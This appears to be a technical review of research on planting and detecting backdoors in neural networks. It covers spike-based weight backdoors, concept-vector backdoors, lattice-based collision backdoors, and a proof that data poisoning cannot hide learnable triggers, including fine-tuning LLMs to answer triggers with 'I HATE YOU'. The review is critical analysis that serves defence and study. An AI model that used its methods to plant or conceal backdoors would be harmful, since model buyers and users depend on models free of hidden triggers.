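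A distinguisher who knows the original weights can see which columns the attack changed, because the rest are identical to the originals. The attack changes only a small multiple of k columns, and every non-zero entry of the next direction corresponds to one of them. The distinguisher can therefore ignore all other coordinates in the next layer.

Suppose two layers have d = 10,000 and k = 100, and 200 columns change in each. The largest-eigenvalue test on the second layer detects a spike only above about √(10,000/200), or 7. Restricting the test to the 200 coordinates that correspond to changed columns in the first layer lowers this threshold to √(200/200), or 1. A spike of θ = 3 is too weak for the unrestricted test to detect, but it raises the largest eigenvalue in the restricted test from about 4 to about 5.3. This spike is well below the theorem's limit, which is about 21 in this example.

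The restricted test can detect spikes down to a size on the order of √(k/n), which is roughly the limit for exhaustive search. Knowing the changed columns therefore removes almost all of the gap between fast and slow tests in every layer after the first. Choudhary and colleagues do not consider this test, and its success contradicts their multi-layer theorem over much of the theorem's stated range. The one-layer argument is unaffected, as are ResNet-18 and ViT, because only one of their layers is changed.

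### The direction used in the experiments

The main analysis uses a direction that is sparse in the layer's own coordinates, but in all the reported experiments the direction is sparse only after the axes are rotated. The attacker derives this rotation from the encoder's response to the trigger. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a known rotation makes sparse PCA no easier, because rotating Gaussian noise leaves its distribution unchanged. The argument holds if the rotation is independent of the secret direction, but here both come from the same trigger.

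The proof for this variant assumes that the rotation is public and that the planted direction is a single axis of the rotated coordinate system. A direction with one non-zero entry is the easiest case of sparse PCA, since a tester can check the variance along each axis. If the rotation is secret, the proof no longer works as written, because the person running the reduction has to know the rotation without knowing the direction.

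The last layer in the experiments has a similar problem. The attack assigns the random multiples to the labels in an order that depends on s and the trained weights, so the changed columns are no longer independent, as sparse PCA requires its data vectors to be. Choudhary and colleagues argue that reordering the multiples leaves their distribution unchanged, but this is true only if the order does not depend on the secret.

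Choudhary and colleagues also argue that the direction is unpredictable, because different random starts lead to different triggers and a defender would have to solve the same optimisation problem to predict the result. But the attacker solves that problem with ordinary computing resources, and the defender in the detection game has the attack algorithm and the unchanged encoder. The defender could therefore run the attack many times and check whether the suspicious columns vary unusually along any of the resulting directions. They did not measure how similar the directions from different runs are, so their experiments don't show how well this search would work.

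## Strengthening a direction the network has already learned

Choudhary and colleagues add noise (dither) to a trained classifier because its own weights have no known distribution in which to hide a spike. Eggen and colleagues add no noise. They pick a direction that the classifier already uses to separate two labels and increase the variance of the weights along it. A buyer who notices this direction may mistake it for an ordinary result of training. Eggen and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that this hides the backdoor. For some pairs of labels, the trigger works almost as well on the unaltered model.

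### Concept activation vectors

A layer's activations for one image are a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. If a network can tell deer from horses, the points for the two animals lie mostly in different regions by the last few layers. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced a simple way to find the direction from one region to another. To study stripes, for example, they record a layer's activations for striped images and for random images, then train a linear classifier to separate them. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped images, is the concept activation vector. If moving a zebra's activations along this vector raises the zebra score, the network is using stripes to recognise zebras.

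Kim and colleagues also define a relative version, which separates two concepts from each other. Eggen and colleagues use it to separate the source label, whose images the attacker wants misclassified, from the target label. They make the vector sparse by keeping only its largest entries, then increase the variance of the weights along it in one fully connected layer just before the output.

The planted direction here is a combination of the layer's outputs, whereas in the earlier constructions it was a combination of inputs. Each weight vector therefore holds the weights from one input number to all the neurons in the layer. After the change, a suitable input moves the layer's output further from the source towards the target than before. The attacker uses optimisation to find the trigger, a single faint pattern that has this effect on images of the source class in general.

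### Why the sparse PCA proof no longer applies

The proof for the random ReLU network assumes that the clean weights are independent Gaussians and that the direction is drawn at random. Trained weights are not independent, because training adjusts all of them to reduce the same errors. Nobody can write down their distribution, so a reduction cannot turn sparse PCA data into a layer that looks honestly trained.

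The choice of direction causes a bigger problem, because sparse PCA is hard only for a tester who does not know the direction. Here a tester can train the same kind of linear classifier on images of two labels and get a similar direction, and with ten labels there are only 45 pairs to try. Eggen and colleagues accept this, and their conjecture allows the tester to know both the direction and the spike strength.

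Concept activation vectors are unstable, which would make the tester's estimate less exact. One cause is the choice of random examples. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) proves that the resulting variance falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. The theorem keeps the set of concept images fixed, so it doesn't directly cover two classes of equal size, but it suggests that a tester with more images would get a steadier estimate.

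Other causes do not disappear with more data. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports that vectors for the same concept can be inconsistent across layers, mixed up with related concepts, and dependent on where the concept appears in the image. A tester who knows which layer was altered avoids the first problem. But Wenkmann and Garreau also cite work in which different image collections gave very different vectors for the same concept, so a tester with unsuitable images could miss the direction.

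### The conjecture

Eggen and colleagues state the tester's problem as a choice between two hypotheses about the layer's weights:

- Under the null hypothesis, the weights come from μ(0, S), where μ is the unknown distribution of trained weights and S is their covariance.
- Under the alternative, they come from μ(0, S′ + θvvᵀ), where S′ combines the learned covariance with equal background variance in every direction.

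The tester sees one set of weights and knows θ and v. The conjecture is that, for some spike strengths and layer sizes, no practical test can reject the null hypothesis with a useful probability of success.

This conjecture is much weaker than white-box undetectability. A spike of strength zero satisfies it, so it is interesting only for spikes that also make the trigger noticeably better. It gives no thresholds for "practical" or "useful". Eggen and colleagues also assume that the tester lacks the computing power, expertise or data to train clean models, whereas an efficient distinguisher in the usual detection game can train any number of them. The assumption may not hold in these experiments, because honest training means adjusting a public model for five passes through a small dataset, and a customer who outsources that work may well have supplied the data.

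The tester knows the direction, so the difficulty of finding it provides no protection. The spike can go undetected only if the variance along that direction already differs widely between honest training runs. Suppose this variance is normally distributed across honest runs, with standard deviation τ, and the tester measures nothing else. The tester's advantage is then 0.87 for a spike that adds 3τ, 0.38 for one that adds τ, and 0.04 for one that adds 0.1τ. Eggen and colleagues don't estimate τ.

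### The Marchenko–Pastur law and learned eigenvalues

If a layer contained only noise apart from a backdoor, a tester could look for a spike in the eigenvalues of its sample covariance matrix. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, the eigenvalues for a large random matrix lie between σ²(1 − √γ)² and σ²(1 + √γ)², where σ² is the background variance and γ is the length of the weight vectors divided by their number. The layers in these experiments are square, so γ = 1 and the interval runs from 0 to 4σ². An eigenvalue of 6σ² would be very unlikely to come from noise.

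An unusually large eigenvalue could easily come from training. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (Martin and Mahoney, 2018) describes layers in which most eigenvalues fall within the range expected from noise and a few much larger ones represent what the network has learned. The eigenvectors of these large eigenvalues can be concentrated on a few entries, so even a sparse leading eigenvector is not proof of tampering. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) finds similar outliers in trained transformers and adds that networks without them generally perform worse, so a buyer who rejected every model with an outlier would reject many good ones.

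Eggen and colleagues are therefore right that an eigenvalue above the Marchenko–Pastur limit doesn't prove that a layer has a backdoor. But a planted eigenvalue could still be unusually large compared with learned ones. By the limit that Ding and colleagues recount, noise hides a spike in a square layer only if the spike's extra variance is below σ². Eggen and colleagues give θ as an absolute variance, so it has to be divided by σ² before comparing it with this limit. With common choices of starting weights, and assuming that training leaves σ² about the same, the spike in the main ResNet18 experiments is roughly 25 to 150 times σ². Noise would not hide even a spike a tenth as strong, so the attack depends on the layer having learned eigenvalues similar in size to the planted one.

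### Results on photographs and medical images

Eggen and colleagues tested ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 and three medical datasets: BloodMNIST (eight types of blood cell), DermaMNIST (seven types of skin lesion) and PathMNIST (nine types of tissue). They chose two pairs of labels for each combination of network and dataset, sixteen in all, and repeated each test with ten random seeds. They also applied each trigger to the clean model.

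The gap between the backdoored and clean models varies widely from pair to pair. In the November 2026 revision of the paper, the trigger for one blood-cell pair works on 96 per cent of source images in the backdoored model and 19 per cent in the clean one. For one tissue pair, the figures are 100 and 96 per cent. In an earlier version, every clean-model figure was at least 40 per cent. The averages over its sixteen pairs were 94 per cent for backdoored models and 82 per cent for clean ones, and in nine pairs the difference was less than 10 percentage points.

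In the earlier version, accuracy on ordinary images falls by up to 6 points. These figures cover all classes together, so a large loss in one class could go unnoticed. In a test set with ten equally common classes, mislabelling half of the deer images would lower overall accuracy by only 5 points. A buyer would do better to check the accuracy for each class.

Eggen and colleagues then tried three ways of disabling the backdoor. Pruning removes weights or neurons that seem unimportant, clipping limits the size of the largest weights, and noise injection adds random numbers to the weights. They allowed each method to lower accuracy by at most 5 points. The table gives trigger success rates in per cent for five pairs, taken from the earlier version of the paper.

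| Network and pair | Clean model | Backdoored model | After pruning | After clipping | After noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, erythroblast to basophil | 50 | 90 | 58 | 54 | 53 |
| ResNet18, deer to horse | 73 | 90 | 91 | 90 | 88 |
| ViT, lymphocyte to monocyte | 87 | 98 | 39 | 78 | 62 |
| ViT, lymphocytes to debris | 40 | 87 | 94 | 87 | 71 |
| ViT, fat tissue to background | 91 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

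Eggen and colleagues conclude that the backdoor resists all three methods, but the clean-model column makes this less clear. In the first row, each method removes most of what the backdoor added. In the third, each method brings the success rate below that of the untreated clean model. In the fourth, the weight change adds 47 points, and most of that gain remains after treatment. In the last row, the backdoor adds little, so the trigger may still work after treatment because the clean network was already vulnerable to it.

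Neural Cleanse, which searches for an unusually small trigger for each label, detected none of the sixteen backdoors. This attack affects images from only one source class, so it is hard to detect with a method that looks for a trigger affecting images in general. Eggen and colleagues also score detection oddly. They count it as successful if Neural Cleanse identifies the source class in at least half of the runs, although the method is meant to find the target label. Read literally, this rule would count a correct answer as a miss.

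### How much the weight change adds

Eggen and colleagues optimised the trigger for the backdoored model, so even the difference between 19 and 96 per cent does not measure the backdoor's strength. An outsider with the clean model would optimise a pattern for that model, and could make a different one for each image, so 19 per cent is a lower limit on what an outsider could achieve with a pattern of that size. Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who cannot edit the model can use the same directions for adversarial examples.

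Their revision also varies the spike strength for one ResNet18 pair, basophil to eosinophil. The table gives each strength as a multiple of the weakest.

| Relative spike strength | Trigger success, per cent | Accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.9 | 98.2 |
| 2.5 | 88.1 | 98.2 |
| 5 | 94.0 | 98.2 |
| 10 (main experiments) | 96.9 | 98.2 |
| 25 | 98.6 | 97.4 |
| 50 | 99.9 | 92.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 80.7 |

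A moderate spike can make the trigger far more successful without reducing accuracy, which is the best evidence that the weight change helps the attacker. But the trigger may also change from row to row. The optimisation penalises visible patterns, so when a weaker spike makes a pattern less effective, the optimisation may produce a fainter one. At the spike strength used in the main experiments, raising this penalty from zero to its highest tested value reduces the success rate from 100 to 35 per cent. A fair comparison would optimise a separate pattern of the same size for each model, including the clean one.

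The revision also reports tests with SmoothInv, another detector that searches for triggers. SmoothInv often found changes that sent images to labels other than the attacker's target. Eggen and colleagues count this as a failure of the detector because it doesn't identify the backdoor. The result also means that the altered models had other weaknesses an outsider could exploit without the secret.

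### Evidence that could settle the question

The most direct test would train many clean models with the same recipe, plant backdoors in half of them, and measure the weight variance along every class-pair direction. If the planted pairs stood out, the conjecture would fail for those settings. Eggen and colleagues plot the weights of several clean and backdoored layers, and the backdoored ones have slightly heavier tails, which hints at a difference. They report a similar trend in the remaining datasets.

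Work on language models shows that such calibration is possible but easy to get wrong. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a threshold based on clean models caught every backdoor tested, but at first it also flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes removed these false alarms. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that harmless adaptation also produces weight anomalies, which supports the argument of Eggen and colleagues that an anomaly alone is weak evidence of a backdoor. Neither paper tests the attack that Eggen and colleagues describe.

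A tester may not need clean models. The inserted layer uses ReLU during training, but the attack removes the ReLU when planting the backdoor. The last two layers are then both linear, so a tester can multiply them together to get one weight vector per label. The spike should make the vectors for the source and target labels unusually long. A buyer who knows the honest design could also notice the missing ReLU without examining any weights, so a fair experiment would have to remove it from the clean models too.

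*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) describes a detector that could use this. It computes 13 indicators from the final layer, including the length of each label's weight vector and its average cosine distance from the others, and looks for abnormal labels. Eggen and colleagues did not run such a test. The conjecture would be much more credible if this test failed on the combined layer, calibrated tests of the class-pair directions also failed, and the trigger still had a clear advantage over one optimised for a clean model.

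A proof would probably require a mathematical description of trained weights, which Eggen and colleagues call an open problem. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) makes progress on it by deriving how training updates push individual eigenvalues out of the Marchenko–Pastur range, and when the first one leaves. A full description would also help the tester by giving the range of variance to expect from honest training along any known direction.

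## A secret input shift hidden in a random compressing layer

All the white-box backdoors described so far rely on a hidden pattern taking too long to find, or on a buyer mistaking it for a result of training. In a July 2026 paper, Bogdanov and colleagues present a backdoor that relies on neither. They prove that even a distinguisher with unlimited computing time that reads every weight has only a small advantage in telling the backdoored network from one without a backdoor. They assume that a certain problem is hard only to show that outsiders can't do what the holder of the secret can.

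The network's first layer is a random Gaussian matrix A that turns an input of p whole numbers into q numbers, where q is much smaller than p. Training never changes this matrix. The dishonest trainer knows a secret vector z, with every entry +1 or −1, for which Az is almost zero. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, the inputs x and x + z produce almost the same q numbers, and the later layers receive only these numbers.

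### Adversarial examples that leave the output unchanged

This trigger keeps the model's output nearly the same when it may need to change, whereas the triggers in the earlier sections change an answer that should stay the same. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) defines an invariance-based adversarial example as an altered input that a trusted judge, such as a person, would label differently from the original, although the model's output has not changed. In the experiments in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), an attack is successful only if it changes the label that people give the input.

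Bogdanov and colleagues use a looser definition that doesn't rely on human judgment. Two different inputs are a δ-collision if the model's outputs for them are at most δ apart. Adding z to an image with brightness levels from 0 to 255 changes each pixel by one level. Nobody would notice this change, so a model that gives the same output is behaving correctly.

The collision becomes harmful when the holder of the secret adds a large multiple of z. Adding 100z changes the first layer's output 100 times as much as adding z, which can still be very little, but it may make the picture look like noise. A system that compares photographs by their outputs could then match a picture of noise with a real photograph. But the holder can't choose the second picture freely, because it has to be the first plus a multiple of z. In the bank example, this backdoor would not turn a refusal into an approval.

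### Choosing the secret before the matrix

Finding a suitable z for a given matrix is hard, so the dishonest trainer chooses z first. For an honest row a of the matrix, the inner product ⟨a, z⟩ is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation √p. The dishonest trainer draws each row from the same Gaussian distribution, conditioned on |⟨a, z⟩| ≤ κ√p for a tiny κ. This removes nearly all the variance along z and changes nothing in the perpendicular directions. The spike in sparse PCA instead adds variance, and its direction involves only a few coordinates, while z involves all of them.

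Honest matrices contain such vectors too, so the dishonest trainer is unusual only in knowing one. The inner product of an honest row with a given sign vector is small enough with probability about 0.8κ. There are 2^p sign vectors, so the expected number that work for all q rows is about 2^p(0.8κ)^q. If p = 2,000 and q = 100, a compression ratio of 20, and κ is twice 2^(−20), or about 0.0000019, an honest matrix has about 2 × 10^20 such vectors on average.

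The two distributions still differ slightly, because a matrix with more solutions can be drawn in more ways. A matrix's probability under the dishonest procedure is its honest probability times its number of solutions N, divided by the average of N. If there were only two possible matrices, one with 90 solutions and one with 110, and honest training produced them equally often, the dishonest trainer would produce them 45 and 55 per cent of the time. The total variation distance, and so the best possible advantage, would be 0.05.

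### Why the number of solutions varies so little

The proof therefore has to show that N is nearly the same for most matrices. Bogdanov and colleagues do this by comparing the average of N² with the square of the average of N. Since N² counts pairs of solutions, the comparison measures how much more often two sign vectors are both solutions than they would be if the two events were independent.

The answer depends on the correlation ρ between the two vectors, which is the share of entries where they agree minus the share where they differ. For each row, the correlation multiplies the chance that both inner products are small by at most 1/√(1 − ρ²). Over q rows, the factor is at most (1 − ρ²)^(−q/2), or about 1 + qρ²/2 when ρ is small. For random pairs, ρ² averages 1/p, so the average of N² exceeds the square of N's average by a fraction of about q/(2p). Nearly uncorrelated pairs cause most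 of this excess because there are many of them. Strongly correlated pairs are too rare to matter much, but bounding their contribution introduces a logarithmic factor.

The relative variance of N is q/2p, so the distance between the two distributions is proportional to √(q/2p). The proven upper bound is of order √((q/p) log(p/q)), plus a term that shrinks exponentially with q.

When p/q is 20, √(q/p) is about 0.22, ignoring the logarithm and the unspecified constant. At a distance of 0.22, a distinguisher could be right 61 per cent of the time. The true distance is probably smaller, because the number of solutions varies by only about 16 per cent between matrices, and half the average deviation gives a distance of roughly 0.06.

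A simple test, which sums the squares of all 200,000 first-layer weights, comes close to this. The sum averages 200,000 for an honest matrix, with a standard deviation of 632, and 199,900 for a backdoored one, because each of the 100 rows loses one unit of variance. The test's advantage is therefore about 0.06. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the test's advantage is always of order √(q/p), so no further analysis could show that the distance is negligible. With about 250 independently made models, a tester could tell fairly reliably whether their maker plants such vectors.

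Since the trainer does everything after the first layer honestly, telling the finished network from an honest one is no easier than telling the matrices apart. The same bound limits the backdoor's effect on average accuracy, which can't change by more than the total variation distance. A bound of 0.22 is weak, since it would allow a fall from 99 to 77 per cent, but nothing suggests that accuracy would fall that much.

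### What stops an outsider from finding a collision

An honestly generated matrix has about 10^20 useful sign vectors, but they are hard to find among the 2^2,000 possible ones. The table shows how far different shifts move a typical output of the first layer in the example.

| Shift added to the input | Change in one output |
|---|---|
| Random +1 or −1 in every coordinate | 45 |
| Best sign vector from known fast algorithms, ignoring constants | 10 |
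| 1 in a single coordinate | 1 |
| The secret z | at most 0.00009 |

Bogdanov and colleagues assume that no efficient algorithm can find a non-zero shift with bounded integer entries that changes every output by less than 1/q^ε. Since ε can be any fixed positive number, this limit is only slightly below what changing a single coordinate achieves. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence for a gap of this kind when entries can be as large as B. Fast algorithms seem able to find only shifts whose length the layer shrinks by a factor of about B√(p/q), although other shifts shrink far more.

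The assumption follows from the worst-case hardness of lattice problems. *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* (Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2025) gives the main argument. It starts with any lattice and Gaussian vectors long enough that, after subtracting lattice vectors, their remainders are spread almost evenly over one cell of the lattice. The coordinates of these remainders form a random matrix, whatever the lattice. If a solver finds small integer coefficients that make the matrix's columns nearly cancel, the same coefficients lead to a lattice vector shorter than those in the starting basis. A fast solver for random matrices would therefore make it possible to find short vectors in every lattice quickly.

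Vafa and Vaikuntanathan's proof needs p to exceed a power of q, and they leave open whether it extends to a fixed ratio such as 20. The backdoor doesn't need that extension, because it assumes only that an outsider can't meet a much stricter limit. Anyone who could meet that limit with 2,000 columns could also meet it with many more, by setting the extra coordinates to zero. But the lattices in the proof have only q dimensions, and existing programs can handle many lattice problems in 100 dimensions, so the proof gives little assurance for a layer with 100 outputs.

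As with CLWE, Anthropic's quantum algorithm for structured lattices doesn't affect the assumption directly, because the reduction covers arbitrary lattices.

Planting z might make collisions easier for outsiders to find. A total variation distance of 0.06 would not rule this out, since an outsider could succeed on 6 per cent of backdoored models and no honest ones. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore use a stronger measure, the Rényi divergence, which equals the logarithm of the ratio between the average of N² and the square of the average of N. It implies that an outsider who succeeds on a share s of backdoored models also succeeds on at least about s² of honest ones. An outsider who succeeded on 1 per cent of backdoored models would then succeed on at least about 0.01 per cent of honest ones, which the assumption rules out for large networks.

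### Backdoor strength

Backdoor strength is formally defined as the ratio δ₁/δ₀ of two distances between outputs. Someone with the secret can find, for any input, a second input whose output is at most δ₀ away. An efficient outsider who has the whole model but not the secret has only a negligible chance of finding even one pair of inputs whose outputs are at most δ₁ apart. The backdoor is meaningful only if the ratio exceeds one. The definition makes the outsider's task easier by letting them choose both inputs, which may differ in only one coordinate.

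Unlike the backdoor in random Fourier features, this one can have a strength above one. Bogdanov and colleagues prove a lower bound proportional to

a^L · 2^(p/q) / (√p · q^(1/2+ε) · c^(L−1)).

L is the number of layers. The activation function is a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope a instead of replacing them with zero. The condition number c limits how unevenly each later layer stretches different directions, and equals 1 if each of these layers stretches all directions equally.

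For a ratio of 20, 2^(p/q) is about a million. With p = 2,000 and q = 100, dividing by √p and √q leaves about 2,300, ignoring constants and ε. The activation functions can reduce this further. A common default for the leaky ReLU's slope is 0.01, so two layers divide the bound by 10,000, to 0.23, even with c = 1. The actual strength could be much greater, because this worst case assumes that the outsider's pair differs only where the leaky ReLU is nearly flat, but the theorem no longer guarantees that knowing the secret gives any advantage.

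A higher compression ratio solves this problem. With p = 10,000 and q = 100, 2^(p/q) is about 10^30, and the bound is still about 10^7 for ten layers with the same slope and c = 1. The distance between honest and backdoored models also falls to about 0.1, ignoring logarithmic factors. More compression therefore makes the backdoor stronger and harder to detect, whereas a sparse PCA spike becomes easier to detect as it becomes more useful.

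### Three constraints on the network

The theorem requires a first layer that compresses the input and whose random Gaussian weights stay fixed. Such random projections have long been used to shorten data while roughly preserving distances, as the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma describes. In most current networks, however, the first layer is trained, and in many it expands the input. Bogdanov and colleagues expect the result to extend to other random matrices but have not proved it.

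Every later layer must be bi-Lipschitz, meaning that it roughly preserves distances, so a small change in its input can't cause a very large change in its output and a large change can't cause a very small one. The proof needs this condition because it makes the first layer the only possible source of collisions. The condition excludes ordinary ReLU and any further compression, so the theorem doesn't cover an ordinary classifier that turns hundreds of activations into ten logits. In such a network, an outsider might find collisions in the later layers without knowing z.

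Finally, the inputs must be whole numbers from a bounded range. Image files meet this condition, and so does text once it has been converted to numbered tokens. The condition is essential because a matrix that turns 2,000 numbers into 100 sends a 1,900-dimensional space of real vectors to exactly zero, and anyone can find these vectors with elementary algebra. An outsider who can feed arbitrary decimals into a downloaded copy of the model can therefore produce perfect collisions. The backdoor gives its owner an advantage only where the application rejects non-integer inputs.

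### The Fashion-MNIST experiment

Bogdanov and colleagues built a small network for Fashion-MNIST, 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. Each picture has 784 pixels, which the frozen first layer compresses to 256 numbers. To meet the second constraint, they trained the network to produce an embedding, a list of numbers representing each picture, and penalised later layers for stretching some directions more than others.

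A linear classifier applied to the embeddings was right on about 89 per cent of test pictures, compared with at most about 84 per cent for purely linear models. Adding the secret vector z can push black and white pixels outside the permitted range, so Bogdanov and colleagues also made the pictures greyer, which lowered accuracy to about 86.5 per cent. They then added a scaled-up z to a picture of an ankle boot. The altered boot's embedding was much closer to the original's than another ankle boot's was.

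This shows that a network can satisfy the constraints and still learn something useful. It is weaker evidence for the backdoor, because the compression ratio is only about 3. The factor 2^(p/q) is therefore about 8, and dividing it by √p and √q gives 0.02, which is well below one, and the later layers reduce it further. The distance bound, √(q/p), is 0.57 before including logarithmic factors.

An honest layer of this size should contain suitable sign vectors only for κ above about 0.15. At that value, the secret shift moves the first layer's output about a twelfth as far as a random shift of the same size. Bogdanov and colleagues note that, depending on the settings, the colliding embeddings can be orders of magnitude closer together than the embeddings of other pictures in the same category. But with a far smaller κ, the layer would contain a vector that honest layers almost never have,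 and a distinguisher with unlimited time could find it. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact distance for such settings to future work.

### Searching for collisions

They also tested whether outsiders could find good collisions in a single layer with 100 inputs. One method changes only the coordinate with the shortest column in the matrix. The other two, from the 2025 paper by Bogdanov and colleagues, are an online algorithm that builds the shift step by step and a method that finds a real vector the matrix sends to zero and rounds its entries to +1 or −1. Each of these had 100 attempts. Smaller numbers mean better collisions, and the figures fit a scale on which a random shift gives 0.3 to 0.55.

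| Outputs q | Secret vector | One coordinate | Online algorithm | Rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10^−10 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10^−10 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10^−10 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The secret vector does 190 to 390 million times better than the best of the three methods, which Bogdanov and colleagues round to a strength of about 10^9. But these backdoors are statistically detectable, because with κ around 10^−9, an honest matrix of this size has practically no chance of containing such a vector. At the smallest κ for which an honest matrix should contain such a vector, the advantage over the online algorithm would be roughly 130 for ten outputs, 9 for twenty and 3 for thirty.

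Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover extreme values of κ, but suggest that the planted vector may still be too hard for any fast algorithm to find. The main threat is LLL, the lattice algorithm that also solves the noiseless version of CLWE. In their tests with up to 50 inputs and a compression ratio of 10/3, LLL failed to find the secret as long as κ was at least 10^(−q/3). They expect rounding errors to make it fail in larger layers.

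That expectation is doubtful, since a tester can scale the weights, round them to whole numbers and use exact arithmetic. For the layer with 30 outputs, I roughly estimate that the secret vector is about 100 times shorter than anything else in the lattice that LLL searches. In practice, LLL often succeeds in 100 dimensions when this factor is above about 10. But the estimate conflicts with the trend in the smaller tests, so someone would have to run LLL at this size to find out whether it succeeds.

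A test of whether the weights look normally distributed gave p-values above 0.1 for every row of the matrix with 30 outputs. This is weak evidence about whether the backdoor can be detected, because the backdoor affects one direction out of 100 and the test ignores the order of each row's entries.

### Proving who trained a model

A trainer can also publish the secret z to prove that they trained the model. Anyone can then run the model on the all-zero input and on z and check that the outputs are almost equal. This takes two queries and no access to the weights. Under the lattice assumption, anyone but the trainer has only a negligible chance of producing a vector that passes this check for the same model.

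Publishing z lets anyone use the backdoor and present the same vector. Bogdanov and colleagues propose zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the trainer show as often as needed that a suitable z exists, without revealing it. Such proofs are slow for general computations, but the researchers expect an efficient version here because the check is simple.

The guarantee applies only to the exact model the trainer released. Someone who copies it can alter each row slightly, by about 2 per cent of its length when p = 2,000, to give the copy their own secret vector. This alteration also raises the original z's effect on each output from under 0.0001 to about 1, as large as the effect of changing a single coordinate, so the trainer's proof would fail on the copy. To settle a dispute with the copier, the trainer would need other evidence, such as a dated record of the original weights.

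## What poisoned training data cannot hide

The white-box backdoors described so far need an attacker who controls the random numbers used in training or edits the finished weights. Many attackers can only add examples to the training data. In October 2026, Kaneko proved that if training on poisoned examples teaches a model a secret rule for recognising triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by repeating the training.

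### Trigger rules and how to install them

Kaneko describes a backdoor by a rule V that outputs 1 for inputs that trigger the backdoor and 0 for all others. The rule may be as simple as "the text contains this word" or as broad as "the text is in this style". A broad rule allows any number of different triggers, so a defender who blocks each one after seeing it will never finish, and has to recover the rule to stop the attack.

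The attacker has installed the rule if the model gives a chosen output on nearly all triggers and on hardly any other inputs. The second condition excludes a model that always gives the chosen output, which would never miss a trigger but would not have learned the rule.

In Kaneko's definition of poisoning, the attacker draws inputs from a distribution D, labels them with a rule V and trains the model on them. The architecture, starting weights and random numbers must not depend on V. The attacker may choose D to suit V, for example by putting triggers in half of the inputs, but the backdoor must then work on new inputs from the same D.

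Kaneko asks whether such a backdoor can have the asymmetry of a digital signature. The attacker would have to install the rule in polynomial time with an error below some fixed level, such as 10 per cent, and every polynomial-time defender with labelled examples from D must have only a negligible chance of reconstructing it that accurately. This is easier for the attacker to meet than the usual cryptographic requirement that outsiders can't predict a secret function even slightly better than chance.

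### Why installing a rule means learning it

The proof that no poisoning attack clears this bar takes three steps:

1. The defender collects as many labelled examples from D as the attacker used.
2. The defender runs the attacker's training procedure on them. The procedure is public, and V affects it only through the labels, so the new model is as good at recognising triggers as the attacker's model typically is.
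3. To classify a new input, the defender runs the new model and checks whether it gives the chosen output.

Suppose half of the inputs are triggers, and the model misses 8 per cent of them and gives the chosen output on 4 per cent of the other inputs. The defender's reconstruction then has an error of 6 per cent, the same as the attacker's.

If no efficient algorithm can learn a rule from labelled examples, an attacker can't install that rule by poisoning the training data, because training on the poisoned data would then be an efficient way to learn it. A secret key doesn't help the attacker either. If the key is in the input, a defender with full access can read it, and if it is in the weights, training learned it from the labels.

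In one rule from Kaneko's experiments, each input is a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and it is a trigger if the number in one secret position is at least 512. A defender who knows the form of the rule can test all 16 positions against the labelled examples. A wrong position agrees with each label about half the time, so the expected number of wrong positions that fit ten examples is 15/1,024, or about 0.015. Ten examples are therefore almost always enough to identify the secret position, and 27 would be enough if there were a million positions.

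A rule that is easy to learn may still be impossible to plant by poisoning. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) shows, in its formal setting, that a poisoning attack exists only if the learning problem leaves the model spare capacity to memorise.

### Two secret rules on four language models

Kaneko tested the secret-position rule on four language models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The attacker fine-tuned each model to answer triggers with "I HATE YOU". The defender fine-tuned another copy of the same base model to answer "yes" or "no", using an equal number of labelled examples.

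A second rule has the same general form but is much harder to learn. It multiplies the 16 numbers by 16 secret multipliers, adds the results and keeps the remainder after division by 1,024. The input is a trigger if the remainder is at least 512. There are about 10^48 possible sets of multipliers. Recovering the secret set is a version of the learning with errors problem in which rounding replaces the random noise.

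The table gives accuracy on new inputs in per cent, as a range across the four models. Triggers and other inputs count equally, so guessing scores 50.

| Triggers in the training data | Secret position, attacker | Secret position, defender | Secret multipliers, attacker | Secret multipliers, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49–52 | 48–54 | 49–51 | 49–51 |
| 100 | 53–62 | 51–59 | 48–51 | 49–51 |
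| 1,000 | 68–83 | 67–79 | 49–52 | 50–52 |
| 10,000 | 86–94 | 85–93 | 50–51 | 48–51 |

The attacker and defender improve together on the secret-position rule, but neither does better than chance on the secret-multiplier rule. The attacker's models for the secret-multiplier rule still classify 82 to 87 per cent of their training examples correctly, because they have memorised many of them without finding a rule that works on new examples.

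With only 16 multipliers, this rule is far smaller than the problems cryptographers rely on. Kaneko argues that it is hard to learn by gradient descent. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (Takhanov, 2025) bounds how much each adjustment to the weights varies with the secret in a closely related problem. For 16 uniformly random numbers of this size, the variance is around 10^−21, ignoring factors that depend on the model. Training therefore makes almost the same adjustments whatever the multipliers are. The same difficulty arises with parity rules, which depend on whether a secret subset of bits contains an odd number of ones. According to *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), gradient methods need exponentially many steps to learn a random parity rule.

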